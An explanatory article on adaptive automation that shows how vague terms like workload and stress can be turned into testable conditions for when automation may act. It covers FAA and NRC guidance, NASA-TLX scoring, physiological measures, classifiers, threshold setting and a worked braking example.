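# Turning vague terms such as workload and stress into measurable conditions for when automation may act

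## What has to be defined before automation may act on workload or stress

Adaptive automation changes its share of the work during operation. In most automated systems, the designers decide in advance which tasks the person does and which the machine does. An adaptive system takes over more tasks when its operator is overloaded and returns them when the workload drops. Engineers and psychologists have studied this approach for cockpits, air traffic control, warships, cars and nuclear control rooms, largely as a remedy for the side effects of permanent automation. People who only watch a machine tend to lose track of the situation, grow complacent and lose their manual skills. Before a machine can respond to "overload" or "stress", its designers have to define measurable conditions for those terms and decide what the machine may do when the conditions are met.

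The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation and runs the country's air traffic control, has long had design guidelines on the subject. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its 2003 design standard, contains nine guidelines on adaptive automation, and three of them concern when it should act:

- Automation should give the most help when the user's workload is highest, and somewhat less when it is lowest.
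- It should not come in unexpectedly, or at a time when the user may not want the aid.
- It should come in at the point where the user ignores a "critical amount" of information.

The agency uses "should" in all three rules but the stricter "shall" in other rules in the chapter. Ahlstrom (2016) kept the three in the next edition, *Human Factors Design Standard*, which the FAA has approved for use in all its departments. Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021) reproduce them unchanged from that edition in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*.

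An inspector would struggle to check a new air traffic control tool against these guidelines. The first would require a measure of workload, a threshold for high workload, and a way to rank amounts of help. The FAA supplies none of these with the guideline. The research it cites in support suggests that adaptive automation reduces mental workload most when "taskload", meaning external demand, is high. Taskload is a different quantity from the workload in the guideline.

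The second guideline depends on what the user expects and wants at a given moment, which no log records. The FAA also qualifies the guideline, noting that users prefer to stay in control but that the system may have to start the help itself when workload changes quickly or unexpectedly. Users are least likely to be expecting help at those moments.

The third comes closest to a test. An overloaded person has to ignore more and more information to reach a decision in time, so a designer can have the automation start helping when the ignored information reaches a critical amount. The FAA doesn't specify that amount, because it says the amount varies with the task and may be best set for each system. It also doesn't explain how a machine would know whether somebody ignored a message or read it and decided that it could wait.

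The first two guidelines can also conflict. If a controller at the busiest point of a shift wants no interruption, automation should give the most help under the first guideline and none under the second. Elsewhere in the chapter, the FAA advises that automation should not interrupt during high workload or at critical moments, because an interruption uses up mental resources and can delay the response to a fault. Starting the help silently doesn't resolve the conflict, since the FAA also warns that silent automation can surprise its users. To reconcile these demands, a designer must specify which help starts, on what evidence, and how much of the user's attention it takes.

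### Workload, task load, stress and operator state

Task load is the demand a situation places on a person, measured by things an observer can count, such as aircraft in a sector or alarms per minute. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that the current tasks take up. The two often diverge. An experienced controller may need little of that capacity to handle twelve aircraft following one another along a single airway, while a trainee may need all of it for five aircraft flying around a thunderstorm. A system that counts aircraft measures task load, so its designers are guessing at the workload.

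Stress is a person's mental and bodily response to demands that feel threatening or beyond their ability to cope. An air traffic controller can be fully occupied but calm, while one with a nearly empty sector may be badly shaken after just watching two aircraft pass too close together. Taking tasks away would relieve the busy controller but might not help the shaken one.

Operator state, the broadest of these terms, means the condition of the person at work, such as overloaded, drowsy, inattentive or incapacitated. Each condition calls for a different response. An overloaded person needs fewer tasks, and an incapacitated person needs the machine to take over entirely. A drowsy person may need more tasks, so the FAA advises designers to avoid extremely low workload as well as extremely high workload.

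Official documents use "workload" and "stress" less consistently. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review manual, quoted by Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, defines workload as the physical, cognitive and other demands that tasks place on staff, which is closer to task load. Cardosi and colleagues quote a US military standard under which designers should minimise decisions made in conditions of "uncertainty, time stress, or workload stress", where stress means the pressure itself and not anyone's response to it. Two manufacturers could therefore both promise help "under high workload" but build machines that act at different times, because one counts aircraft and the other measures the air traffic controller's response.

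### From a term to an authorisation condition

An authorisation condition is a testable statement of when an automated system may act, on which tasks and with how much independence. To write one, designers must choose an indicator, a threshold that triggers the automation, the tasks covered and the authority granted. Suppose an air traffic controller is responsible for one sector of high-altitude airspace, and the requirement is "automation shall help when the controller is overloaded". The figures that follow are illustrative and do not come from an operational system.

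An indicator is something measurable that stands in for a state nobody can observe directly. The designers might apply the FAA's idea of ignored information by counting the messages from neighbouring sectors that have gone unanswered on the screen for more than 60 seconds. This count is easy to log, but its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure, is less certain. A controller under no strain may leave a routine message for two minutes because something else matters more. The number of aircraft would be even easier to count, but it measures task load rather than the controller's state. Rating scales and bodily measures assess the controller more directly, but they have their own difficulties.

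The trigger is the event or reading that starts a change in what the automation does, and the invoking threshold is the value of the indicator at which the trigger fires. If designers lowered the threshold from four unanswered messages to three, the system would have higher sensitivity (the share of true overload cases it catches) but lower specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly leaves alone). Help would then start more often for a controller who was coping. Every threshold for a given indicator involves this trade-off.

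A single threshold also makes the system unstable. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the NRC, describe an operator whose performance drifts above and below a set point every few seconds, switching the automation each time. They warn that this could distract the operator and disrupt the work, and that the problem can be worse with physiological measures, which rise and fall quickly. The usual solution is hysteresis, a higher threshold for switching help on than for switching it off. In the controller's sector, help might start at four messages and stop only when one or none is left. The designers could also require the count to stay at four or more for 30 seconds before help starts, and then keep it on for at least three minutes. O'Hara and Higgins found that the research offered few answers about how long that minimum should be.

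Designers also have to define which tasks the automation will take over. In the example, it handles routine transfers, in which the controller tells departing pilots to contact the next sector and passes on the flight details. The controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Experienced controllers perform the steps of a transfer as one habit, and the FAA advises designers to automate all of such a habit or none of it, because automating part of it brings no advantage and may worsen performance. The tasks also have to match the cause of the overload. In some studies, adaptive automation failed to improve performance, and O'Hara and Higgins attributed these exceptions to a mismatch between what the task demanded and what the automation offered. If a cluster of converging aircraft has overwhelmed the controller, automating routine transfers may free some time without making it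 easier to keep those aircraft apart.

The last choice is how much authority to give the automation. The FAA's standard contains a ten-level scale, which dates back to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978 and runs from no assistance to a system that acts without human intervention. Four levels are enough to write most conditions, though.

| Authority | What the system may do | In the controller's sector |
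|---|---|---|
| Advise | Offer all the options, a few of them, or one | Lists the flights that are due for transfer |
| Act with consent | Carry out an action once the user approves it | Prepares each transfer and sends it on a keypress |
| Act unless vetoed | Give the user a limited time to object, then act | Shows each transfer for ten seconds, then sends it |
| Act alone | Act first and inform the user afterwards, if at all | Sends each transfer and marks it as done |

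Each grade takes some of the controller's attention. A request for consent interrupts the controller at the busiest time. A veto takes less attention, but a controller who doesn't respond may have agreed or may never have seen the notice. The FAA advises that automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred action when uncertainty and risk are greater, and it reserves high levels of automation for tasks with little of either. Under that advice, a machine might send routine transfers by itself but could only propose how to separate two converging aircraft.

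O'Hara and Higgins report principles for military systems that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo proposed in 2007. Under these principles, a system should, at least at first, either ask permission before it invokes automation or announce that it will do so unless overridden. It may, however, carry out specific responses without permission for safety or crew protection. These principles therefore let automation act alone in some of the same high-risk situations where other guidance restricts it most. The time available to make a decision explains much of this difference. The FAA generally wants users to be able to override automation, but makes an exception when they don't have enough time to decide.

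O'Hara and Higgins add a distinction from Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) between two operator failings that a machine might detect, failing to respond when needed and responding wrongly. Inagaki and Sheridan suggested that people can accept a machine that does what they cannot do or have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. Designers have to decide separately whether a condition permits the machine to send a forgotten transfer and whether it permits the machine to block a transfer it classifies as mistaken.

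They also have to separate the authority to start helping from the authority to act once the help is on. A system might switch itself on without asking and then do no more than list flights. Another might wait for the controller's command and then send every transfer alone. With both points settled, the requirement for the sector could read as follows:

> When four or more messages have each gone unanswered for over 60 seconds, and this has lasted 30 seconds, the system announces that it will take over routine transfers. Unless the controller declines within ten seconds, it takes over and sends each transfer without asking. It keeps the task for at least three minutes, then hands it back once no more than one message has been unanswered for over 60 seconds. It may suggest ways to separate aircraft but may never issue the instructions itself.

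An examiner with the system's log could check every clause. Whether four is the right number remains an empirical question.

### What can start the change

The unanswered messages are one of several kinds of trigger. O'Hara and Higgins draw on a 1992 classification of system-initiated triggers by Parasuraman and colleagues, and treat an operator's command as another kind.

| Family | What starts the change | Strength | Weakness |
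|---|---|---|---|
| Operator command | The person asks for it | Keeps the person in control and avoids surprises | Adds a task when the person may already be busy |
| Critical event | Something happens that will change the demands | Needs no measurement of the person | Takes it for granted that the event overloads whoever is on duty |
| Operator performance | The person misses a task or falls below a set standard | Concerns the work itself | Fires only after performance has slipped |
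| Bodily signals | A reading such as heart or brain activity crosses a limit | Could start help before performance slips | Readings change fast and pick up noise from movement |
| Model of the operator | A model of the person's resources, strategies and intentions predicts a need | Can allow for what the person is trying to do | People differ greatly in how they use automation |
| Combination | Two or more of these together | Depends less on any single trigger | Nobody has settled which to combine, or how |

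The message count is a measure of operator performance, and like other such measures, it triggers help only after the controller's work has begun to pile up. A critical event for the same sector might be the closure of a runway at a nearby airport, which would send aircraft into holding patterns. The system could then start helping before any message went unanswered. But it would also help a controller who was managing well, because the event is only a proxy for the controller's state.

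Either the operator or the system can decide when automation changes its share of the work. Automation is adaptable if the change happens only when the operator asks for it, and adaptive, in the narrower sense, if the system starts the change. O'Hara and Higgins use "adaptive" for both, and some of the disagreement in the literature comes from this difference in usage. The substantive disagreement is about a tradeoff between effort and disruption. Operators who have to ask for help must notice the need, decide and act when their workload is already high, and they sometimes leave the help off because switching it on takes too much effort. A system that starts by itself spares them this work, but the change can disorient or distract them, and their performance may dip for a while.

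In the studies that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed, operators generally preferred to command changes in automation themselves. Steinhauser and colleagues argued in 2009 that the system should control the adaptation, with the human able to step in when it fails to recognise new conditions. O'Hara and Higgins were not persuaded, because they saw considerable support for operator-commanded changes and unsolved technical problems with system-controlled ones, especially in getting reliable physiological readings from people moving about a control room. They did see an advantage in letting either the operator or the system start a change, since an operator who understands the situation perfectly may still lack the time to respond.

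### The missing guidance on thresholds

O'Hara and Higgins also surveyed the guidance available to designers. They judged that of the NRC and the FAA to be perhaps the most detailed, but found nothing in it on how to set invoking thresholds, how many different divisions of labour an operator can keep track of, or how long each should last at a minimum. Most of the triggers used in experiments had worked well enough to switch the automation, but the research gave little insight into how to determine the point at which they should fire.

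In a companion report, Higgins and colleagues assessed each of the NRC's review criteria and graded the guidance on invoking thresholds as insufficient. The closest they found was an appendix note that switching between levels of automation takes mental effort and that designers must therefore take care over the triggering mechanism. They rated the guidance on informing the operator much higher. NRC staff can already check that a display warns of an impending change in time for the operator to override it, identifies the condition that triggered it, and confirms the change afterwards. A reviewer could therefore establish that operators will know why the automation has stepped in, but would have no criterion for judging whether it stepped in at the right point.

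Later guidance shows little sign of having closed the gap. When Cardosi and colleagues drafted a new automation chapter for the FAA in 2021, they removed all nine guidelines on adaptive automation. They set aside six for future guidance on training and the other three, on when automation should act, for separate guidance on human-automation teaming that was then in development. Those three still included the "critical amount" of ignored information without giving a figure for it.

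In the nuclear field, *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026) is the fourth revision of the manual that NRC staff use to judge control room designs. It lists minor updates to five sections, a new section on integrating the resources of the interface, and general changes to readability and formatting. The section on automation systems is not among the five. The NRC's interim guidance, *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (March 2026), helps staff draw up a review plan suited to each application. The agency describes this approach as process and methods rather than prescriptive guidance. Neither document lists a method for setting thresholds among its changes or aims, so the gap that O'Hara and Higgins reported in 2020 appears to remain open.

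For now, Higgins and colleagues suggest that reviewers question applicants about their design, adapt existing criteria, extrapolate from general principles and examine the applicants' own test results, including those from validation of the complete system. The designer then proposes the number and must provide the evidence for it.

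## Measuring workload and stress, and setting a limit

Designers have to choose what to measure before they propose a threshold for overload. Researchers use three kinds of workload indicator: people's ratings of their own workload, their performance on a task, and signals from their bodies. Some are available only after the work is over, while others are updated many times a second. All of them also change for reasons unrelated to workload.

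### Ratings by the people doing the work

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988 after three years of development. They saw that ratings on earlier scales varied widely between people and that the sources of workload differed from task to task, and they designed the index with both problems in mind.

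After a task, the respondent rates it from 0 to 100 on six subscales. The respondent then goes through all 15 possible pairs of subscales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times a respondent picks a subscale is its weight, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, the researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the products and divides by 15. Suppose the air traffic controller in the earlier example fills in the form after a busy hour:

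| Subscale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 75 | 4 | 300 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 1,005 |

The weighted score is 1,005 ÷ 15 = 67. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, a shortcut known as Raw TLX. The controller's raw score is 300 ÷ 6 = 50, because the low rating for physical demand now counts as much as the high one for mental demand. According to MeasuringU, a research consultancy, the raw score was more sensitive than the weighted score in some studies and made no difference in others. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) favours the full procedure because the two averages can differ greatly in specific cases. Anyone setting a limit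 of 60 would have to specify which score to use, since only the weighted score crosses that limit here.

The NASA-TLX is too slow to trigger automation. In *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance*, an experiment on prolonged simulated flight, participants took about 30 seconds to complete it after each 20-minute phase. Someone overloaded in the fourth minute would have reported it 16 minutes later, as part of one figure for the whole phase. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) point out that respondents also have to merge many recollections into one number, and that short peaks can influence it disproportionately.

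Shorter ratings reduce the delay. In air traffic control studies, researchers use the Instantaneous Self-Assessment method, in which a controller presses one of five buttons every few minutes to report a level between under-used and overloaded. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale is a similar single rating for drowsiness. These ratings come close to real time, but each one interrupts the work, and a missing answer could mean overload or inattention. People may also have reasons to answer falsely. Some airlines have pilots tell each other when they are "red", but *The Crew Workload Manager*, a 2011 paper by Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues on a cockpit prototype, notes that some pilots might be reluctant to admit it.

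### Performance and bodily signals

Performance on the main task is a poor indicator of workload, because a person can often keep it steady by working harder. Researchers therefore add a secondary task to measure spare capacity. Matthews and colleagues describe a typical version in a driving simulator, where a beep sounds every four to eight seconds and the driver presses a button as fast as possible. When driving takes up more of the driver's capacity, less remains for responding to the beep, so the driver reacts more slowly.

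This gives a reading every few seconds, and reaction time has a true zero, which a rating scale lacks. But reactions also slow in curves, perhaps only because the driver's hands are busy steering. The method also works only if the two tasks draw on the same mental resources. Under Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, looking and listening use partly separate pools of attention, so a spoken task could miss an overload that is mainly visual. In a working control room, an artificial beep would add work when the controller is already busy. Counting unanswered messages, as in the earlier example, avoids this because answering them is already part of the controller's job.

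Bodily signals need no answer from the person. Four are common:

| Signal | How researchers record it | Usual change with mental effort | How fast | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability | Electrodes time the gaps between heartbeats | The gaps become more even | Usually a minute or more of data | Breathing, posture, movement, emotion |
| Skin conductance | A weak current passes between electrodes on the fingers | Rises as the sweat glands become active | A few seconds | Heat, movement, emotion |
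| Pupil size | A camera films the eye | The pupil widens | About a second | Light, emotion |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrodes on the scalp pick up electrical activity in the brain | Slow theta waves at the front of the head strengthen, and alpha waves weaken | Seconds | Eye and muscle movement, drowsiness |

All four can run continuously through a shift. Their speed makes them attractive as triggers, but a fast reading is useful only if its changes reflect workload.

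### Evidence on agreement between measures

*The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) tested whether different measures of workload largely agree, as they should if workload were a single quantity. In the study, 150 people operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. In four scenarios, they looked for threats, detected changes, or did both at once. The researchers recorded EEG, heart activity, blood flow in the brain, oxygen in the frontal cortex and eye movements, and collected NASA-TLX ratings.

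Several measures responded to the differences in demand. The length of eye fixations and an index derived from EEG distinguished one task from two, while other measures separated the two single tasks more clearly. Each measure also gave consistent readings for the same person. Yet the researchers could not find a general workload factor, meaning a shared pattern that would show that the measures reflected one underlying quantity. Correlations between the NASA-TLX and the bodily measures hardly exceeded chance. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014), an earlier analysis of this simulation, found several factors, each tied to a single type of sensor.

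Two workload measures can both respond to demand and still correlate weakly across individuals, because sensitivity is judged by group averages. Suppose a harder task raises a group's average heart rate by eight beats a minute and its average NASA-TLX score by 20 points. Both measures are sensitive to the task, but the people whose heart rates rise most may not be the ones who report the largest rise in workload. A system designed to help the five most loaded people in the group could therefore pick a different five with each measure.

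Different measures can rank the same tasks differently. In a simulated nuclear control room, 81 participants checked controls, watched gauges for changes, and operated the controls. NASA-TLX ratings and oxygen levels in the frontal cortex were both highest when participants watched the gauges, but EEG, as usually interpreted, indicated that this task imposed the lowest workload. Blood flow in the brain and the interval between heartbeats indicated that checking controls was the most demanding task. A designer who wanted to automate the hardest task could use this experiment to justify automating either gauge watching or control checking.

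Vreede (2018) found a similar result with professionals doing a familiar task. For *Mental workload measurement*, a student thesis, 20 tugboat captains went through two simulated scenarios. Only a few measures responded to the change in demand, and the correlations between the measures did not indicate a single kind of workload. However, 20 people are too few to estimate correlations precisely, and the difference between the scenarios may have been too subtle.

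Other studies have found agreement between ratings, bodily signals and secondary tasks. Matthews and colleagues noted in 2019 that this evidence may be stronger when researchers follow one person over time, which is also how an adaptive system would use a sensor. They accepted that noisy sensors and small samples explain part of the disagreement between measures, but doubted that better instruments would remove it, because a person's impression of being busy, the body's response and the division of attention need not change together.

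As an authorisation condition, "workload is high" therefore has no fixed meaning until the designer names the measure. Replacing an EEG sensor with a heart monitor would change who gets help and when, so the evidence for the old threshold would not cover the new one. The rule for combining sensors also affects how often the system steps in. If two readings each cross their limits 10 percent of the time, independently of each other, a system that steps in when either crosses would do so 19 percent of the time, and one that requires both would do so 1 percent of the time.

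Combining measures can still help with prediction. In the ground-vehicle simulation, seven measures of workload and stress together explained about 40 percent of the differences in how accurately people detected changes, more than any single measure did. Ratings and bodily signals each added predictive information that the other lacked. Designers can use such a combination to predict missed changes on that task without assuming that it measures workload in general.

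### The dispute over folk models

Before these results appeared, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) had argued in *Human factors and folk models* that the field's terms for mental states were everyday notions presented as scientific concepts. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of people to trust automation too much. They objected that researchers using such "folk models" replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into measurable parts, that no result can prove the models wrong, and that people apply them to situations they were never meant for. They proposed that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

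Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 with *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, which cited a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure workload through behaviour, bodily signals and ratings, supplemented by computer models. They also argued that workload is a falsifiable concept and distinct from performance. That distinction matters for adaptive automation because two controllers may separate their aircraft equally well while only one has the capacity to deal with an emergency.

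The later measurement studies weaken both positions. They count against treating behaviour, bodily signals and ratings as interchangeable measures of one thing. They also count against the view that workload cannot be falsified, at least when it is defined as a single factor shared by all the measures, because the ground-vehicle study tested for that factor and found none.

According to *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), different instruments should correlate strongly, and one can replace another, if workload is a real but hidden state. If workload is only a convenient summary of what one instrument records, a NASA-TLX score has no meaning beyond the questionnaire. The paper cites a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. Its own experiment on a computer task found little evidence that the NASA-TLX agreed with a newer questionnaire, or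 that either was sensitive to the differences that matter to interface researchers.

Matthews and colleagues describe a way to use workload scores without settling what workload is. Under an "operational" approach, which De Winter proposed in 2014, a workload score is the result of a stated procedure, and its value lies in predicting something important, such as errors. This suits automation triggers well, but a score validated for lane-keeping in a driving simulator cannot be assumed to be predictive in a control tower.

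The argument continued when Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of human factors*, criticised the field for treating people as components of a work system. Endsley and Sasangohar (2025), in *Human factors and ergonomics*, defended it against a separate critique by de Winter and Eisma, whom they accused of choosing evidence selectively. Endsley and Sasangohar's most detailed figures concern situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on, rather than workload. They cite a review in which 89 percent of studies with objective measures of it found a link to performance. For the NASA-TLX, they refer to research on how different measures capture different aspects of workload, which does little to support a single threshold.

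### Classifiers and new people, days and tasks

Engineers often feed several bodily signals into a classifier, a program that learns from labelled recordings to sort new ones into categories. The Honeywell prototype that Dorneich and colleagues described in 2011 used brain and heart signals to show each pilot's workload as low, nominal or high on a display that both pilots could see. An advisory appeared when one pilot's workload was high and the other's low, or when both were high. The pilots then decided whether to divide the tasks differently. The team reported that such classifiers had reached accuracy in the 90 percent range in earlier work. It planned to check the prototype's sensors against the NASA-TLX. That standard is doubtful because sensor readings and NASA-TLX scores correlated only weakly in the ground-vehicle study.

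The meaning of a classifier's accuracy depends on how the recordings were labelled. Researchers commonly label a recording "high workload" because they made the task harder at that point. The classifier then learns to recognise signals that accompany high task load, and its accuracy measures how well it distinguishes the experimenter's difficulty settings. If a person found the hard version easy and the classifier labelled their recording "low", that would still count as an error.

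Classifiers also tend to be less accurate outside the conditions they were trained in. Baldwin and Penaranda reported in 2012 that networks trained on EEG from one memory task classified that task well but did poorly on others. Classification is difficult across sessions even when the person and the task stay the same. In a competition reported by Roy and colleagues in 2022, 11 teams tried to recognise three levels of difficulty in EEG from a later session with the same people. The best entries were less than 60 percent accurate, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

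Classifying workload in new people is harder still, because individuals differ in which signals respond to demand. For example, demand may show mainly in one person's heart rhythm and mainly in another's EEG. One remedy is to assess each new operator briefly with several sensors and then choose the signals that work for that person. For an authorisation condition, the designer would need separate accuracy figures for people, days and tasks absent from the classifier's training data, and would need to state how often each operator must repeat the calibration.

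### Stress

"Stress" is harder to turn into a condition than "workload" because official definitions disagree about whether it means outside pressure or the person's response. ISO 10075, the international standard on mental workload, uses it for outside pressure, as does the US military standard quoted earlier. ISO 10075 defines mental stress as the total of the outside influences that affect a person mentally. It calls the immediate effect within the person mental strain, which depends on the individual's condition and ways of coping. Most psychologists and almost all ordinary speakers, however, use "stress" for the response.

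The bodily signals of stress also occur in other states. The sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, speeds up the heart, activates the sweat glands and widens the pupils during fear, but also during concentration, excitement and exercise. A controller who has just run back from a break may have the same heart rate as one who has just noticed two aircraft converging.

Researchers tried to separate two sources of stress, overload and criticism, in people managing simulated drones. In one condition, they increased the number of drones from two to six and shortened the time available. In the other, they sent participants messages suggesting that they were performing badly, regardless of their actual performance. Both conditions increased fast EEG activity and heart rate variability, with no significant difference between them. In questionnaires, however, overload greatly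 increased ratings of workload and distress, while criticism raised both only modestly and made people less engaged. Automation that relied on the sensors would have taken drones away from people who were discouraged rather than overloaded. The rise in heart rate variability was unexpected, because researchers usually treat a fall as a sign of mental load. One possible explanation is that participants were working to control their emotions.

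People also hide strain by adjusting how they work to protect their performance, according to a theory the psychologist Robert Hockey set out in 1997. They compare their results with a goal and make small adjustments with little effort. When these are no longer enough, they can try harder, which keeps performance up but causes fatigue and bodily strain, or they can lower the goal by working less accurately or dropping less important tasks. Either choice can leave the main task looking normal. The effects appear instead in neglected side tasks, simpler ways of working and tiredness afterwards.

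Hockey's account explains why performance triggers tend to fire late. By the time a controller fails to keep aircraft separated, they may have no effort left in reserve. The account also explains how ratings can mislead. People who drop part of their work may feel no busier than before, like the naval officers in one simulator trial who reported normal workload while leaving tasks undone. The message count in the earlier example helps here because answering messages is the kind of side task that people drop first.

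### Ways of drawing the limit

Planners have long set workload limits by time. They estimate how long each task takes, add up the times for all the tasks in a period, and divide by the time available. A common rule is that people should be occupied no more than 70 to 80 percent of the time. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, has used 70 percent, or 42 minutes of measured work in an hour, as the point of overload when estimating how much traffic a sector can handle.

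Queueing theory shows why the limit should be well below 100 percent. In the simplest model, tasks arrive at random, vary randomly in length, and the person handles them one at a time. If *u* is the share of time occupied, the average wait before a task gets attention is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) times the average task length. For tasks that take 15 seconds on average:

| Share of time occupied | Average wait |
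|---|---|
| 70 percent | 35 seconds |
| 80 percent | 60 seconds |
| 90 percent | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 95 percent | 4 minutes 45 seconds |

Delays grow faster as workload rises, but there is no sudden change at 70 or 80 percent. The right limit depends on how long a task can safely wait. If the average wait must stay under 30 seconds, the limit is 67 percent, and if 90 seconds is acceptable, it is about 86 percent. An observer can time a radio call but not the thinking that precedes it, so the method misses some of the work. People also shorten their tasks when they are busy, as Hockey's theory predicts, so the estimated times may be wrong at the load where the limit applies. The rule works better for planning staff and traffic than for detecting that a particular controller is overloaded.

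Another approach is to compare a score with published ones. According to *Mental Workload in Neuropsychology*, in 2015 Rebecca Grier gathered over a thousand overall NASA-TLX scores from more than 200 publications and grouped them by type of task. The median for tracking tasks, in which people follow a moving target, was 51. A designer could use these scores to set a limit at, say, the 80th percentile.

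*How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?*, Hertzum's 2021 review of 87 studies, provides the figures to test that idea. In studies of real healthcare work, the 80th percentile of raw scores was 70. The average across studies was 63 for nurses and 40 for physicians, with standard deviations of 14 and 9. A limit of 70 would thus be half a standard deviation above the average for nurses but more than three above it for physicians, so nurses would cross it regularly and physicians almost never. The percentile doesn't show which group is making more errors. Hertzum also found that laboratory scores did not transfer directly to real settings, so designers can't set the limit in a simulator and assume it will hold on a ward.

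Researchers disagree on which words to attach to NASA-TLX scores. Three health studies use incompatible bands: *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot*, *Factors influencing fatigue, mental workload and burnout among Chinese health care workers*, and *Workload, Usability, and Engagement with a Mobile App Supporting Video Observation*. A fourth, *Construction and evaluation of a predictive model for high mental workload risk*, uses a single cut-off of 65 for nurses. The last two columns below show how each study's bands or cut-off would classify the raw and weighted scores of the controller in the worked example.

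| Study | Score of 40 | Score of 50 | Score of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *User Experience Evaluation of a Spinal Surgery Robot* | Rather high | High | High |
| *Factors influencing fatigue, mental workload and burnout among Chinese health care workers* | Mild | Moderate | High |
| *Workload, Usability, and Engagement with a Mobile App Supporting Video Observation* | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| *Construction and evaluation of a predictive model for high mental workload risk* | Not high | Not high | High |

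The nurses' cut-off comes from a pooled average of 65.24 in earlier research. If scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of all nurses will count as high risk, regardless of how dangerous their work is.

A "red line" would avoid this circularity because it marks the workload at which performance breaks down. One possible red line comes from a 2013 radiation oncology paper, whose abstract appears in *Sample records for workload assessment task*, a collection on the US portal Science.gov. The abstract describes controlled experiments in which performance appeared to decline at NASA-TLX scores of 55 or more. If 55 were a universal limit, nurses in the average study would be past the point of decline.

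Results from a single laboratory task are also evidence against a universal limit. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* covers 19 articles on a battery of simplified cockpit tasks. Questionnaire scores were clearly lower for easy versions (25 on average) than for hard ones (63). But scores ranged from 10 to 56 for easy versions and from 45 to 77 for hard ones, so a score of 50 could have come from an easy version in one laboratory and a hard version in another.

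The link between ratings and performance is also weak. Matthews and colleagues compiled ten performance measures from studies of demanding tasks, each with at least 101 participants. Higher overall NASA-TLX scores went with significantly worse performance on only four. The strongest correlation was −0.35, so the score accounted for about 12 percent of the differences in performance between people. Each person could still have a red line, because these correlations reflect differences between people, not what happens when one person passes a breaking point. To establish a red line, Matthews and colleagues would require evidence that the questions suit the task, that people's wish to look good does not distort the answers, that the questions reflect one underlying factor, that scores predict performance and objective measures, and that using the limit improves safety or performance.

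Setting limits relative to each person's baseline accounts for differences between people. Suppose one controller has a resting heart rate of 55 and another has one of 75, and during a busy spell they reach 70 and 78. A fixed limit of 75 would trigger help only for the second, whose heart rate has barely changed. A limit of ten beats above rest would trigger it only for the first. Researchers routinely make this correction for heart rate but rarely for workload ratings, although people may also differ in how much workload they report for a trivial task.

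The correction depends on when the designers take the baseline. Somebody who arrives tense or unwell starts from a raised level, so the system will underestimate any further rise. If it updates the baseline every day, it may come to treat weeks of strain as normal. A baseline also doesn't help with a person whose heart rate hardly responds to mental work. The limit of ten beats is as arbitrary as the limit of 75 until someone has recorded how that controller's work changes when their heart rate gets that high.

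## Calculating when a machine should act on an uncertain reading

A reading above the threshold makes overload more likely but doesn't prove it. Whether a machine should act on the reading depends on how often the machine errs, how much its action helps, and how much harm a mistaken action does. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, put these factors into equations for driving to test the principle that a human must always have final authority over automation. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic similarly requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances.

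### Braking for a driver who has not reacted

Suppose the car ahead slows sharply. A computer in the following car judges whether the situation is unsafe and, if so, whether the driver is braking. Only if it detects danger and no braking does it act, by either sounding a warning or applying the brakes. Either judgment can be wrong, so the analysis needs several probabilities. The values here are illustrative.

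| Symbol | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | The computer recognises a real danger | 0.95 |
| *n* | It recognises that the driver isn't braking | 0.98 |
| *r* | The driver brakes in time after a warning | 0.8 |
| *f* | It sees danger in a safe situation | 0.01 |

To help a driver who has failed to brake, the computer must recognise both the danger and the inaction. If its two judgements fail independently, the probabilities multiply:

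- Warning prevents the accident: *d* × *n* × *r* = 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.745
- Automatic braking prevents the accident: *d* × *n* = 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931
- Computer steps in wrongly in a safe situation: *f* × *n* = 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098

In 1,000 dangerous situations with an inactive driver, warnings would prevent 745 accidents and automatic braking would prevent 931. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that the brakes always work when the computer applies them. Under that assumption, warnings can never prevent more accidents than braking, because a warning also depends on the driver responding.

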